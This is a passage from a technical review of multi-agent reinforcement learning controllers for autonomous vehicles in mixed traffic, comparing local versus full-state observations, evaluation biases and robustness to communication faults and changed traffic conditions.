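The learning problems were most visible in the Bay Bridge experiments when many vehicles were learning. At a penetration rate of 10%, most of the training runs that Vinitsky and colleagues show converged quickly to a good policy. At 40%, the reward swung rapidly during training. A policy's score could drop from good to below 2, which meant that most vehicles had stopped. The outflow varied little between runs of the same policy, so Vinitsky and colleagues attribute the swings to independent learners continually changing one another's surroundings.

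They suggest trying MADDPG or QMIX. If Lyu and colleagues are right, a central critic like MADDPG's would have steadier targets but send noisier updates to the policies, and the potential noise grows with the number of vehicles. QMIX cannot represent the entrance payoffs, because each vehicle's best action there depends on what the other does. COIN's results are more encouraging. Its structured critic beat independent TD3 with up to 40 vehicles, but on roads where the main task is to avoid collisions.

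Yan and colleagues report that their training converged well for every seed and setting and took two to four hours on a desktop computer, whereas the Bay Bridge controllers took 24 hours to train. But their vehicles had a simpler task in some ways, because they chose from only six actions and the simulator handled the fine control. Yan and colleagues also used PPO, which learns only from recent experience, and varied the traffic from episode to episode. Any of these differences might explain the improvement, so it can't be attributed to the central critic alone.

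To deal with the instability, Vinitsky and colleagues tried several learning rates and other settings, did 35 training runs with the best ones, and kept one controller from those runs. This is a sensible way to choose a controller for the road, because only one will be used, but it is much less suitable for comparing designs.

If results are normally distributed across seeds, the best of 35 runs will be, on average, about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean. Suppose two observation sets give the same mean outflow, but with standard deviations of 20 and 60 vehicles an hour. Their best runs would then be about 42 and 126 above the mean, so the less reliable design would appear better by 84. That is as large as many of the differences between observation sets on the Bay Bridge road. The bias is likely to be greatest at 40% penetration, where training was least stable. When scores fluctuate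 during training, choosing the best one can favour a lucky moment as well as a lucky seed.

Choosing the best of 35 training runs also hides how often training fails. If only one run in ten produced a good controller, the chance of getting at least one in 35 runs would still be 97%. The ± figures in the outflow results do not show the failure rate, because they come from repeated tests of the selected controller. Yan and colleagues average over five seeds and Zhang and colleagues over eight, so their figures include bad training runs. Comparing such an average with a best-of-35 result puts the averaged method at a disadvantage.

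Many papers give readers too little information to make this correction. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (2022) examined how researchers in this field report experiments. Of the 75 main papers it covered, 53 reported their independent training runs, and only 26 gave the number of test runs per evaluation.

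## Comparing throughput under local and full information

The difference in throughput between a local and a full-state controller measures the throughput lost by using only local information if the controllers differ in nothing else. Both need to be tested on the same road, among the same simulated human drivers, with the same available actions and the same reward. They also need the same traffic, ideally the same list of arrivals, because one burst of vehicles can start a jam that lasts for the rest of a run.

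### What to hold equal

Training also affects the comparison, because a controller that gets more training steps, or more attempts at finding a good learning rate, will usually look better whatever it observes. Gujgiczer and Szabó (2026), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning-based Control in a Yield-sign Controlled Intersection*, compared a single learning car with four cars that learn together. They trained some versions for 39,000 steps and others for 30,000, and changed the rewards along the way. This made the training curves incomparable, so they judged the cars by collisions and arrivals in 100 test episodes. Those results can be compared directly, but a difference could still come from the extra steps or the new rewards.

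The *BenchMARL* library can enforce some of this discipline by running different algorithms, networks and tasks under one set-up. Its developers built it because they think the field faces a reproducibility crisis.

A controller should also be judged by a measure it cannot raise while reducing throughput. In *Scalable Multiagent Driving Policies For Reducing Traffic Congestion*, Cui, Macke and colleagues (2021) trained a controller to maximise average speed on a simulated motorway merge. Speed rose from 7.3 metres per second with human drivers to 19.3, but the number of vehicles leaving fell from 1,558 an hour to 1,379, and the number entering fell from 1,725 to 1,408. A vehicle that drives slowly at the entrance keeps others off the road, and the average excludes those still waiting to enter. Counting the vehicles that leave avoids this problem.

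Comparing throughput takes more than one road and more than one level of demand. On an uncongested road, every controller lets nearly every vehicle through, and results from one road may not carry over to another. In *IntersectionZoo*, Jayawardana, Freydt and colleagues (2024) tested popular multi-agent algorithms on driving to cut emissions at junctions and found that they struggled to generalise across traffic scenarios.

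A comparison also needs throughput with no control as a baseline and throughput with good traffic signals as a rough estimate of what the road can carry. A gap of three percentage points between controllers matters more if signals add four points over the baseline than if they add thirty.

### Four roads and five penetration rates

The comparison by Yan and colleagues in 2024 comes closest to meeting these conditions. They trained their paired controllers on a ramp joining a two-lane motorway, a three-way junction, a four-way junction, and the narrowing road from the Bay Bridge experiments. They trained a separate controller for each penetration rate (5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%). The local version had a view of either 100 or 50 metres.

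Every setting had five random seeds. The researchers tested each controller on 20 episodes of 1,200 seconds at each demand level, with randomly varying flows and turning rates. Throughput is the percentage of arriving vehicles that leave, averaged over seeds and episodes. Even on a free-flowing road it is about 98%, because vehicles that arrive in the last 20 seconds or so cannot get through before the episode ends.

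The table gives the results at the highest demand on each road.

| Road and arrivals per hour | Controller | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowing road, 3,000 | 50 m view | 60.8 | 60.6 | 61.9 | 60.3 | 59.0 |
| | 100 m view | 63.0 | 62.3 | 66.7 | 67.6 | 67.0 |
| | Full state | 62.0 | 64.5 | 65.7 | 67.8 | 61.6 |
| Three-way junction, 2,500 | 50 m view | 63.8 | 64.4 | 67.1 | 69.1 | 64.6 |
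| | 100 m view | 61.9 | 65.0 | 65.2 | 68.1 | 67.8 |
| | Full state | 64.0 | 66.5 | 67.6 | 60.6 | 63.9 |
| Four-way junction, 2,500 | 50 m view | 57.5 | 59.6 | 59.1 | 57.4 | 58.8 |
| | 100 m view | 57.5 | 58.8 | 59.1 | 58.4 | 58.8 |
| | Full state | 58.4 | 58.8 | 58.7 | 59.1 | 57.8 |
| Motorway ramp, 4,500 | 50 m view | 79.0 | 79.2 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 80.8 |
| | 100 m view | 79.2 | 79.3 | 79.5 | 79.9 | 80.8 |
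| | Full state | 79.2 | 79.4 | 79.8 | 80.0 | 80.8 |

Without control, the narrowing road lets through 51.9%, the three-way junction 53.6%, the four-way junction 54.0% and the ramp 79.0%. All the controllers therefore match or beat uncontrolled traffic here, even when only 5% of vehicles are autonomous.

The researchers tested four demand levels on each road. At the lowest, every controller scored between 97% and 100%, as did uncontrolled traffic. The other three levels have 60 pairs that each compare a full-state controller with a local one that has a 100-metre view. The full-state controller did better in 28 pairs and worse in 23, and nine were ties. The differences below, in percentage points, are averages over these demand levels and all penetration rates.

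| Road | Gain from widening the view from 50 m to 100 m | Gain from replacing the 100 m view with the full state |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowing road | +7.9 | −0.2 |
| Three-way junction | +0.6 | −1.0 |
| Four-way junction | +0.9 | −0.6 |
| Motorway ramp | 0.0 | +0.1 |

Seeing farther helped substantially on only one road, and there the benefit stopped at 100 metres.

The ramp has little to gain from any controller. Yan and colleagues think this is because its parallel merging lanes already give drivers room to organise their own merging. They also found that, at 4,000 arrivals an hour, an 80% penetration rate cut the time already waited by vehicles that had not yet got through from 174 seconds to 139.

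At 80% on the ramp, the three controllers have the same throughput at all four demand levels and the same waiting times to a tenth of a second. Networks trained separately on different inputs seldom drive identically. These controllers may have learned a rule that ignores the input, such as always choosing the speed limit, or the published table may contain a copying error. In either case, the ties provide little evidence about the value of information.

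### The narrowing road and the three-way junction in vehicles per hour

Two cases at 40% penetration show how much the effect of information on throughput can differ. The last column gives each controller's gain over no control as a share of the gain from traffic signals.

| Controller | Narrowing road, 3,000 arriving | Share of signals' gain | Three-way junction, 2,500 arriving | Share of signals' gain |
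|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,557 | 0% | 1,340 | 0% |
| 50 m view | 1,809 | 50% | 1,728 | 48% |
| 100 m view | 2,028 | 93% | 1,703 | 45% |
| Full state | 2,034 | 95% | 1,515 | 22% |
| Traffic signals | 2,061 | 100% | 2,153 | 100% |

On the narrowing road, extending the view from 50 to 100 metres adds 219 vehicles an hour, and extending it to the whole map adds six more. The best controllers that Vinitsky and colleagues trained on the same layout, with data from the whole road, also reached 2,034 vehicles an hour at this penetration rate, so that may be close to the maximum for such vehicles there.

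Controllers with a 50-metre view performed worse as the share of autonomous vehicles rose. With 2,000 vehicles arriving per hour, they let through 93.2% at a penetration rate of 5% but 82.0% at 80%. With a 100-metre view, throughput rose from 92.9% to 99.9%. Yan and colleagues point to this road's higher speed limit, which spreads vehicles out. A car moving at 20 metres per second that brakes at 4.5 metres per second squared needs 44 metres to stop. With a 50-metre view, it would have to brake hard as soon as it saw a queue and could do little to keep the queue from growing.

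At the three-way junction, where the vehicles that matter are close together, the controller with the full state achieved less than half the throughput gain of either controller with a local view. Throughput was 60.6% with the full state, 68.1% with the 100-metre view and 69.1% with the 50-metre view, so the controller with the least information did best.

### What traffic signals achieve

The signals at the two junctions are the virtual ones that Yan and colleagues designed in 2021. They use the full state and hold back autonomous vehicles on chosen routes. With 80% of vehicles autonomous and 2,500 arrivals an hour, they let through 86.1% of vehicles at the three-way junction, 17 points more than the best vehicle controller, and 70.8% at the four-way junction, 11 points more.

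The comparison gives a minimum for the value of the full state at the three-way junction. At 80% penetration, the full-state vehicle controller had the same information as the signals but reached only 63.9%. Each vehicle could choose to stop, so together they could probably have held back one route at a time, as the signals did. Most of the 22-point gap must therefore come from training. Local and full-state controllers perform almost equally at junctions, but both are far from the best possible. A local controller might or might not be able to do much better.

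On the narrowing road, the baseline is ALINEA, a feedback rule that adjusts how fast a traffic light admits vehicles. The best local controller with a 100-metre view beat it at 2,000 arrivals an hour (99.9% against 97.8%) and at 2,500 (84.5% against 82.4%), and came within about a point of it at 3,000. But Yan and colleagues took the ALINEA figures from the study by Vinitsky and colleagues, which used different test runs with steady arrivals, so the two-point lead is weak evidence that the local controller is better.

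### Why the full state did not help more

At the three-way junction, the full state beat the 100-metre view by an average of 1.6 points at penetration rates of 5% to 20%, but trailed it by nearly five points at 40% and 80%. Yan and colleagues suggest that distant vehicles make the input larger and the training harder while adding little useful information. If that were the whole explanation, the full state should have done worse at every penetration rate, because the number of vehicles on the map depends little on how many are autonomous.

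Yan and colleagues also attribute the drops in throughput at high penetration rates to the 6¹⁶ joint actions available to 16 active vehicles. But the local and full-state controllers choose from the same joint actions, so the number of actions alone cannot explain why one did worse than the other.

The size of the joint action space also explains the results poorly. Halving the number of active vehicles from 16 to eight would cut the possible joint actions from 2.8 trillion to 1.7 million, so if size were the cause, the largest losses should appear at 80%. But at the three-way junction, the full-state controller did worst at 40% and partly recovered at 80%. The controller with a 100-metre view lost almost nothing between the two rates on either road.

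The size of the joint action space better explains the signals' large lead. Suppose a junction clears only if eight vehicles all stop at the same moment. Early in training, when each vehicle picks one of its six options at random, they all stop together about once in 1.7 million attempts. The virtual signal at the three-way junction has four options, so random choice finds the right one in four attempts on average.

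The full-state version also updates other vehicles' vectors, which may contribute to the difference. These updates involve only active vehicles, so their effect should grow with the penetration rate, while the effect of the wider view should not. The reversal at the three-way junction fits the updates better than the wider view, but the other roads show no such clear pattern, and the experiments cannot separate the two changes.

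The random error is also unknown, because the published table gives averages without any measure of spread. If throughput varied between seeds with a standard deviation of σ points, the difference between two averages of five seeds would have a standard error of σ√(2/5), or 0.63σ. The 7.5-point deficit at the three-way junction exceeds two standard errors only if σ is below about 5.9. With σ = 3, most of the differences in the table would be smaller than two standard errors (3.8 points) and could be due to chance.

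A few failed training runs could also explain the full-state controller's deficit. If successful full-state runs reached 68% and failed ones did no better than uncontrolled traffic, two or three failures out of five would bring the average to about 60.6%. The researchers report good convergence only for "the proposed method", meaning the local controller.

Tuning, by contrast, probably favoured the full-state controller. Yan and colleagues searched for the best learning rate, batch sizes, reward factors and other settings using that controller at 30% penetration, then used the same settings for the local one. The local controllers performed comparably without separate tuning, which strengthens the finding that they lose little. If they had been tuned separately, their lead at junctions might have been larger than the table shows. A fair comparison would tune each version separately with the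 same number of trials.

### A merge where one extra number made the difference

Cui and colleagues compared a central and a local controller on a smaller road, a 600-metre stretch of motorway. It takes 2,000 vehicles an hour, 10% of them autonomous, and a ramp adds 200 human-driven ones. The central controller controls up to five autonomous vehicles. Its input is the speed of each and the speeds and distances of the vehicles directly ahead and behind, so it receives less than the full state. They trained each version three times, kept the best run of each and tested it in 100 simulations.

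| Controller | Vehicles leaving per hour |
|---|---|
| Human drivers only | 1,558 ± 3 |
| Local: the vehicle itself and those directly ahead and behind | 1,611 ± 11 |
| Also the distance to the merge, and the position and speed of the next merging vehicle | 1,675 ± 10 |
| Also the average speed of traffic up to the merge | 1,791 ± 7 |
| The same inputs with the best reward found | 1,797 ± 7 |
| Central | 1,804 ± 7 |

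The paper reports no significant difference between the best local controller and the central one, and describes the local one as relying only on existing sensors. But the local controller also needs the average speed of all vehicles between itself and the merge, which a car's own radar cannot measure because the distance can be hundreds of metres. Without this average, throughput was 117 vehicles an hour higher than with human drivers, less than half the central controller's gain of 246.

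One number summarising the traffic ahead was therefore about as useful as everything else the vehicles observed. This resembles the Bay Bridge results, where a count of the vehicles in the bottleneck accounted for much of the benefit. The finding also suggests a cheap compromise between local and full information, since a roadside detector could broadcast an average speed to every car at once.

As in the Bay Bridge study, the ± figures do not include random variation in training. The local version also had an advantage in selection, because the researchers tried nine reward settings for it and three for the central one.

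Cui and colleagues then used a simplified model of Interstate 696 in Michigan, with more than three kilometres of road before the merge and five after it. Central control of up to 30 vehicles did worse there than human drivers alone. Throughput was 937 vehicles an hour with human drivers, compared with 367 under central control with a reward for outflow and 638 with a reward based on speed and spacing.

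Besides the growth in joint states and actions, they give two reasons. The controller does not affect most vehicles on such a long road, which makes the reward very noisy, and the effects of an action take a long time to reach the exit.

Restricting control to a short window around the merge solved much of the problem. A controller trained from scratch in this window achieved a throughput of 1,013 vehicles an hour. One trained on the small merge and used in the window without further training reached 1,017, about 9% more than human drivers. Both controllers are still centralised within the window, so the improvement came from narrowing the scope of control. The researchers did not test their local controller on the long road, so the experiment cannot show whether it would have scaled better.

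### Comparisons that change more than the information

Other studies compare controllers they call "centralised" and "decentralised" but change several things at once. Wei, Liu and colleagues, in *Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Control with Proximal Policy Optimization*, placed 30 human drivers and three, six or nine autonomous vehicles on a ring road. They compared a policy that used only each autonomous vehicle's own speed and gap, one that added the states of the neighbouring autonomous vehicles, and one that used the states of all autonomous vehicles.

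The joint policy for all vehicles learned best, but the policy that used neighbours' states nearly matched it when nine vehicles were autonomous. Using the states of more neighbours also raised the reward. Average speed is a fair measure here because the number of vehicles on a ring is fixed, so a policy cannot raise the average by keeping vehicles out.

Two problems weaken the result. The central policy learned from a reward shared by all vehicles, while the individual one learned from each vehicle's own speed, so the reward could explain part of the difference between them. The published set-up also seems inconsistent. With 36 vehicles on a ring of 230 metres, each has 6.4 metres, little more than the length of a car. The published speeds approach 30 metres per second, at which the simulated drivers would keep far larger gaps, so either the length of the ring or the speeds must be wrong.

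Irshayyid's 2024 Oakland University dissertation, *Highway Merging Control Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied central and local control where a lane ends. In the central version, one network observes fourteen vehicles and decides when each of the four in the ending lane should request a merge. In the local version, any number of vehicles can arrive, and each observes only what is within eight metres ahead or behind. The central version ran in a purpose-built simulator and the local one in SUMO, with different traffic and measures, so their results cannot be compared directly.

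The local results still suggest that a merging vehicle may not need to see far. With a speed limit of 10 metres per second, the best local controller got 1,499 vehicles an hour through, compared with 1,304 for a rule that makes the two lanes alternate. At 20 metres per second, the figures were 2,135 and 1,333. An eight-metre view was probably enough because each vehicle chose only whether to ask to merge now or stay in its lane, while the simulator handled speed and spacing.

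Irshayyid also varied the information in the reward, but not what the vehicles could observe. One reward used the average speed of each merging vehicle and the vehicles it could observe, and another used the average speed of all vehicles before the lane ended. At 20 metres per second, the reward covering all vehicles gave 2,135 vehicles an hour, against 1,987 for the local one. At 10 metres per second, the two rewards gave almost equal throughput. Designers may therefore be able to raise throughput by including distant information in the reward, without giving it to the vehicles on the road.

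In a final chapter, vehicles learned and drove on local observations, without the central critic. They earned lower rewards and learned less steadily than vehicles trained with the critic. This compares training methods, and the vehicles without the critic also learned from individual rewards instead of a team average. The chapter gives no throughput figures.

### Measuring the distance from the best policy

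A shared test bed would make matched comparisons easier. The University of Arizona's *OpenCDA-MARL Cooperative Intersection Benchmark Dataset* (2025) contains maps of a 12-lane junction, traffic settings of up to 500 vehicles an hour, and the best trained controllers from four learning algorithms. The algorithms' names do not indicate what each vehicle observes, so the release alone does not pair a local controller with a full-state one. If 500 an hour is the total for the junction, one vehicle arrives about every seven seconds, which is too light to cause the kind of congestion in which information mattered on the narrowing road. A researcher could reuse the maps with heavier traffic.

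Even a perfectly matched comparison cannot show how far each controller falls short of the best possible. Han, Zhang and Meng (2026), in *Policy Optimality Measurement for Multi-Vehicle Decision-Making*, propose a score for this. They argue that throughput and success rates can hide poor policies, for instance when vehicles avoid every crash by waiting. Their reference is a tree search that tries out many sequences of joint actions from a given traffic state and estimates the value Q(a) of each joint action a. They turn these values into probabilities,

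π_ref(a) = exp(Q(a)/κ) / Σ exp(Q(a′)/κ),

where the sum runs over all joint actions a′ and a larger κ spreads the probability more evenly. The score of a policy π is then

M = exp( −Σ π_ref(a) log[π_ref(a)/π(a)] ).

It equals 1 if the policy matches the reference exactly and approaches 0 if the policy almost never takes an action the reference favours.

One study tested controllers on a 250-metre stretch of a four-lane city road. All of them were trained centrally and drove on local observations. The study's own method averaged 0.97 for lane changes and 0.99 for speed, compared with 0.66 and 0.77 for a simple network. If a local controller comes that close to a search that uses the whole state, relying on local information can have reduced performance only slightly on that road.

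But the score does not measure throughput directly. In the example of two vehicles at the bottleneck entrance, with κ = 0.5, the reference gives a 46% probability to each of the two outcomes in which only one vehicle goes. If each vehicle decides by coin toss, they average 1.25 and score 0.63. If they follow a left-lane-first convention, with the left vehicle going 99% of the time and the right one 1%, they average 1.97 but score 0.025, because the right vehicle almost never goes alone, though that outcome is equally good. A local controller that coordinates by a fixed convention could therefore score badly while carrying more traffic.

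A method can also score highly while often disagreeing with the search. In one test, the best method kept its joint score above 0.91 throughout but chose the search's preferred joint action only 16% of the time, which suggests that the reference spread its probability over many actions. Computing the score also requires a probability for every joint action, and 16 vehicles with nine options each have about 1.9 × 10¹⁵ joint actions.

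Han and colleagues did not evaluate a controller that used the full state while driving. A local controller can score low because of missing information or poor learning. Comparing a full-state controller with the same search would help separate these causes, because that controller has all the information the search has.

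## Testing robustness to changed traffic, lost links and failures

Most throughput figures for learned controllers come from traffic similar to their training traffic, with every input arriving on time. On a real road, the share of autonomous vehicles changes through the day, messages arrive late or not at all, and computers crash. Full-state controllers have more inputs to lose, while local controllers have less information with which to detect that the traffic has changed.

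### A test plan

A robustness test keeps the trained controller fixed and changes one condition at a time. Each run with a fault needs a matching fault-free run, with the same arrivals and the same random behaviour by the human drivers. Fan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) pair runs this way in *SIGN-MAPPO* to test a junction controller. They divide the average difference between paired runs by the standard deviation of the fault-free runs, which puts travel times and collision rates on one scale.

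It also helps to run the test with only human drivers, which shows whether the faulty controller has become worse than no controller. Another run, using a second controller trained in the changed conditions, shows how much of the loss was avoidable. Without this second controller, it is easy to attribute a loss to the original controller's fragility when the road conditions are simply harder.

Experiments support only some entries in the last column below. The others follow from what each design depends on.

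| Change | How failure shows | Design it hurts more |
|---|---|---|
| Different penetration rate | A queue in front of an empty bottleneck, or a jam inside it | Any design trained at a single rate |
| More vehicles | More collisions and unfinished trips | Full state with a fixed-length list |
| Human drivers change lanes | A jam although autonomous vehicles hold back | Any design at low penetration |
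| Shorter sensor range | Late, hard braking | Local |
| Late or missing messages | Longer waits, then collisions | Message-passing and full state |
| False messages | Braking for nothing, or entering an occupied gap | Full state |
| Central computer stops | Many vehicles lose their commands at once | Central computer |

Measuring a low collision rate takes a long test. Fan and colleagues ran their main test for 45 episodes of 90 vehicles, or 4,050 vehicles in all, so their collision rate of 0.10% represents about four vehicles and perhaps only two crashes. Even if no vehicles had collided, the true rate could have been as high as 0.07%, at the 95% confidence level.

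### Penetration rates that differ from training

Vinitsky and colleagues found that, on the Bay Bridge road, a controller tested at a penetration rate it was not trained at did worse than one trained at that rate. The right waiting time depends on the number of human drivers behind each autonomous vehicle, which changes with the penetration rate, so a vehicle trained at one rate learns the wrong waiting time for another.

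Suppose the bottleneck can carry 1,800 vehicles an hour, and a controller trained at 10% penetration has learned to release one group every 20 seconds. The table shows what happens if it keeps that interval at other penetration rates.

| Penetration rate | Vehicles per group | Right interval between groups | Vehicles released per hour at one group every 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 40 s | 3,600 |
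| 10% | 10 | 20 s | 1,800 |
| 20% | 5 | 10 s | 900 |
| 40% | 2.5 | 5 s | 450 |

At a 5% penetration rate, the controller sends in far more than the 2,500 vehicles an hour at which this road almost always jams. At 40%, it leaves the bottleneck three-quarters empty. The actual controllers did better, because most of them observe the number of vehicles in the bottleneck and can correct their timing. Still, a controller trained at 10% with the minimal and aggregate observations did much worse at 40% than one trained at 40%. The hand-designed controller has the same weakness, since its best settings also vary sharply with the penetration rate.

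A road operator could train one controller per penetration rate and switch between them, but would then have to estimate the current rate from sensors or past data. Vinitsky and colleagues instead trained "universal" controllers, drawing a new rate between 5% and 40% at random for each training run. How these compared with controllers trained separately for each rate depended on the observations they used. With the minimal and aggregate sets, the universal controller lost about 100 vehicles an hour at 5% but gained about 250 at high rates. With radar and aggregate data, it carried about 1,850 vehicles an hour at every rate, and probably lost nothing at low rates and up to 180 vehicles an hour at high ones.

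The universal controller's gain of 250 is probably due to the specialists trained at 40% learning badly, as their unstable reward curves suggest, while more varied training traffic helped the universal controller avoid this. The universal controller cannot be inherently better, because a specialist with the same observations could in principle drive exactly as it does.

A full-state controller could count the autonomous vehicles and adjust its timing. But Yan and colleagues trained a separate controller for each rate, so their throughput results cannot show whether counting helps.

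### Searching for the best training conditions

Zhang, Macke and colleagues (2021) compared training conditions to find robust policies. They used a single-lane motorway with a ramp, and gave each vehicle almost the same local observations that Cui and colleagues used, including the position and speed of the next merging vehicle. They trained 30 policies, one for each combination of three inflows, five penetration rates, and random or even spacing of the autonomous vehicles. They tested the policies at penetration rates up to 40%, with 100 simulations per condition.

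The most robust policy was trained at 30% penetration, with the highest inflow (2,000 vehicles an hour) and random spacing. It significantly outperformed human traffic at every penetration rate from 1% upwards. At 1%, only about twenty autonomous vehicles arrive in an hour.

Training with random spacing produced better policies, even in tests with even spacing. Zhang, Macke and colleagues attribute this to more varied training data. When 30% of vehicles are autonomous and spacing is random, an autonomous vehicle has no human drivers between it and the next autonomous vehicle behind 30% of the time, and five or more 17% of the time. With even spacing, it nearly always has two or three. Training with one share of autonomous vehicles therefore includes many of the situations that occur with other shares.

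Random spacing alone is not enough, though. The Bay Bridge traffic was also random, and the controller trained with 10% automated vehicles still failed at 40%. At 10%, more than half of the groups have at least six human followers, so short groups rarely come one after another. Training with a share near the middle of the range covers both extremes better.

Zhang, Macke and colleagues chose the best of 30 policies by its results on the test conditions, so those results somewhat overstate its performance. Their tests on two new roads avoid this problem. One of these roads had a second ramp 200 to 800 metres after the first. The policy beat human traffic at every distance, but its advantage was smaller when the ramps were closer together. At short distances, a queue at the second ramp interfered with traffic at the first, and vehicles approaching the first ramp could not observe that queue.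 When the ramps were farther apart, each was more like the single ramp used in training. A controller with information about the queue might have done better, but the study did not test one.

The second new road was a two-lane motorway where human drivers could change lanes. Autonomous vehicles made up 10% to 40% of the traffic in the right lane, and there were none in the left lane. They raised outflow by about 4% and roughly doubled average speed. Fewer drivers left the right lane once it was less congested, so the policy reduced the disturbance that lane changes cause.

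### Lane changes and a shorter radar range

Lane changes did much more harm at the Bay Bridge bottleneck. Vinitsky and colleagues trained their controllers with lane changing disabled, then tested them with it enabled for human drivers. Outflow dropped sharply at low penetration rates. When one autonomous vehicle moved off, drivers queuing in other lanes moved in behind it, so the autonomous vehicles still waiting no longer held them back. At higher rates, another autonomous vehicle soon reached the front of the lane and closed the gap.

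SUMO moves a vehicle between lanes instantly, so the loss may be smaller on a real road. Training with lane changing enabled did not give strong results either. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest forbidding lane changes with painted lines, or blocking them by having autonomous vehicles line up side by side. The second remedy, which they did not test, requires vehicles to coordinate across lanes, so messages might help.

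They also took controllers trained with unlimited radar range and limited the range to 140 metres in one test and 20 metres in another. The controllers still required a full list of neighbours, so for each vehicle out of range the researchers entered an imaginary human-driven one at the limit of the range, moving at 5 metres per second. This worked better than filling the missing entries with −1.

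The universal controllers lost little performance when radar was poor. Vinitsky and colleagues conclude that these controllers rely more on road-level data than on the vehicle's own sensors. This makes them dependent on the roadside detectors that count vehicles in the bottleneck. A test of that dependence would remove the count from a trained controller while leaving its radar intact. The controller trained on radar alone cannot show the effect of losing the count, because it never learned to rely on it.

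### More vehicles, and different drivers

Zhang and colleagues tested COIN, which uses information about other vehicles only in training, with different numbers of vehicles. At the intersection, they trained it with 30 vehicles and tested it with 6 to 36. More than 90% of vehicles reached their destinations when there were fewer than 24. With 36 vehicles, 84% did, about ten percentage points more than with the next best method. At the roundabout, they trained it with 40 vehicles and tested it with up to 48. The success rate was close to 100% in light traffic and fell slightly as the number of vehicles rose.

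These tests use only 20% more vehicles than training did. They also include no controller trained with 36 vehicles, so the drop at the intersection could come from denser traffic or from a mismatch with training. COIN can at least run with any number of vehicles, because each car acts on its own observation, whereas a central network with inputs for five vehicles, like that of Lifshits and colleagues, cannot accept a sixth.

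Fan and colleagues tested a system in which the first vehicle in each lane, if autonomous, decides ten times a second whether to stop or go. They varied more conditions, changing the number of lanes, the demand, the penetration rate and the human drivers' temperament one at a time. The collision rate never exceeded 0.36%, and every vehicle got through. Reducing the penetration rate from 75% to 25% lengthened the average crossing from 18 to 24 seconds, which is mild compared with the Bay Bridge failures. A vehicle at a junction can check whether its path is free now, whereas one entering the bottleneck commits a whole group of followers.

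Their last test combined heavy demand with mostly aggressive drivers, and added sudden acceleration, emergency braking and forced lane changes. The collision rate rose to 8.42%, compared with 0.10% under heavy demand alone. Every vehicle still cleared the junction and crossing times hardly changed, so throughput alone would not have revealed the failure. Fan and colleagues attribute the rise to the abrupt manoeuvres, which make predictions from a driver's past motion out of date. That is plausible, but the test changed several things at once, and no run added the manoeuvres alone.

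### Late and missing messages

Some studies include imperfect links but test them at only one mild setting. *MARL-CC* (2025) simulates 20 connected vehicles with an average delay of about 50 milliseconds and a 5% chance of losing each message. A vehicle at the maximum speed of 15 metres per second moves 75 centimetres during that delay. *DCT-MARL* (2025), which controls platoons, notes that most studies consider either delay or loss, but not both. It varies which vehicles communicate to handle both.

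Fan and colleagues tested a wider range of conditions. Each autonomous vehicle receives the states of the others by radio, while a roadside unit observes the human drivers and broadcasts their states. The autonomous vehicles also exchange their intended stop or go decisions, and each uses a rule to settle conflicts locally. When a message does not arrive, the receiver uses the last valid one.

They first delayed the state messages by 30 to 180 milliseconds, then dropped 10% to 50% of them. Completion and collision rates stayed close to those in the fault-free runs, and crossings took one to two standard deviations longer. Delaying or dropping the messages about intentions, on a link that was already slightly faulty, changed no measure by more than about a third of a standard deviation.

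Losing half the messages is a mild test when vehicles send ten a second. If losses are independent, the newest record is at least half a second old only 0.5⁵, or about 3%, of the time, and a vehicle travelling at 13.9 metres per second moves seven metres in half a second. But a real outage may block every message for several seconds. In three seconds the same vehicle covers 42 of the 55 metres over which the controller acts, while its neighbours still have its position from when the link failed.

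Removing the exchange of intentions completely had a larger effect. The share of vehicles that got through fell from 97.5% to 90.8%, and the collision rate rose from 0.10% to 1.22%. Fan and colleagues did not test a complete loss of the state messages or of the roadside unit. Losing the unit would probably be worse, because the vehicles get their information about human drivers from it.

Smith, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication for Autonomous Vehicles*, trained vehicles with delayed messages from the start. They also added a safety shield, which changes the planned command as little as possible while requiring

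dh/dt ≥ −λh,

where h is a safety margin, such as the gap to another car minus the smallest acceptable gap. With λ = 0.5 per second, a car with a 10-metre margin may close the gap at up to 5 metres per second, and one with a 2-metre margin at only 1. The shield enlarges the margin to allow for late data. If two cars approach each other at 15 metres per second and the data are 0.2 seconds old, the gap may be 3 metres smaller than it appears. If no safe command exists, the car makes an emergency stop.

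The table gives their results on a simulated motorway, from 50 test episodes per controller. Delays are in simulation steps, and the return is the discounted reward.

| Controller | Delay in the test | Collisions | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with varying delay | 0 to 5 | 0 | 139.7 |
| Trained with a fixed delay of 2 | 2 | 2 | 125.2 |
| Trained with a fixed delay of 5 | 5 | 1 | 161.9 |
| Trained with random noise instead of delay | 2 | 10 | 95.1 |
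| Trained without delay | 2 | 15 | 75.7 |
| Trained with delay but no shield | 2 | 42 | 28.8 |

Training without delay reduced performance, and removing the shield reduced it more. Little can be concluded from the smaller differences. The longest delay gave the highest return, probably because of chance in training. Older data cannot raise the best achievable reward, because a vehicle with fresh data could always wait before using them.

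Smith and colleagues then ran the controllers on one-tenth-scale cars. On a three-lane track with up to two obstacles, controllers trained with varying delay had no collisions. Cars with the radio link disabled could still drive on their own sensors, but they took 7% to 9% longer and collided once in the one-obstacle tests and once in the two-obstacle tests. The shield overrode the driving policy 18.7% of the time without communication and 11.4% with it.

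Smith and colleagues compare cars that have the link with cars that lack it, but do not report a test in which the link fails partway through a manoeuvre. Their comparison therefore doesn't show that a car can fall back safely when that happens. The shield also gets neighbouring cars' states by radio. Its enlarged margin allows for data up to a limited age, but the data keep getting older during an outage. To protect against radio failure, a shield needs to get neighbouring cars' positions from the car's own sensors.

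The same applies to the driving policy. A network that combines its own vector with its neighbours', as IntNet does, needs training runs in which some or all of the neighbours' vectors are missing. Attention makes this easy, because masking every distant vehicle turns the full-state version of Yan and colleagues' network into something close to the local one. But a network trained only with the full state has not learned to drive with those vehicles masked.

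### False messages

Neither Fan and colleagues nor Smith and colleagues tested false messages, which a faulty sensor or an attacker could produce. Smith and colleagues come closest by training an additional critic to estimate how badly a policy could do if its observations were slightly wrong, but a message reporting a vehicle that does not exist would be a larger error.

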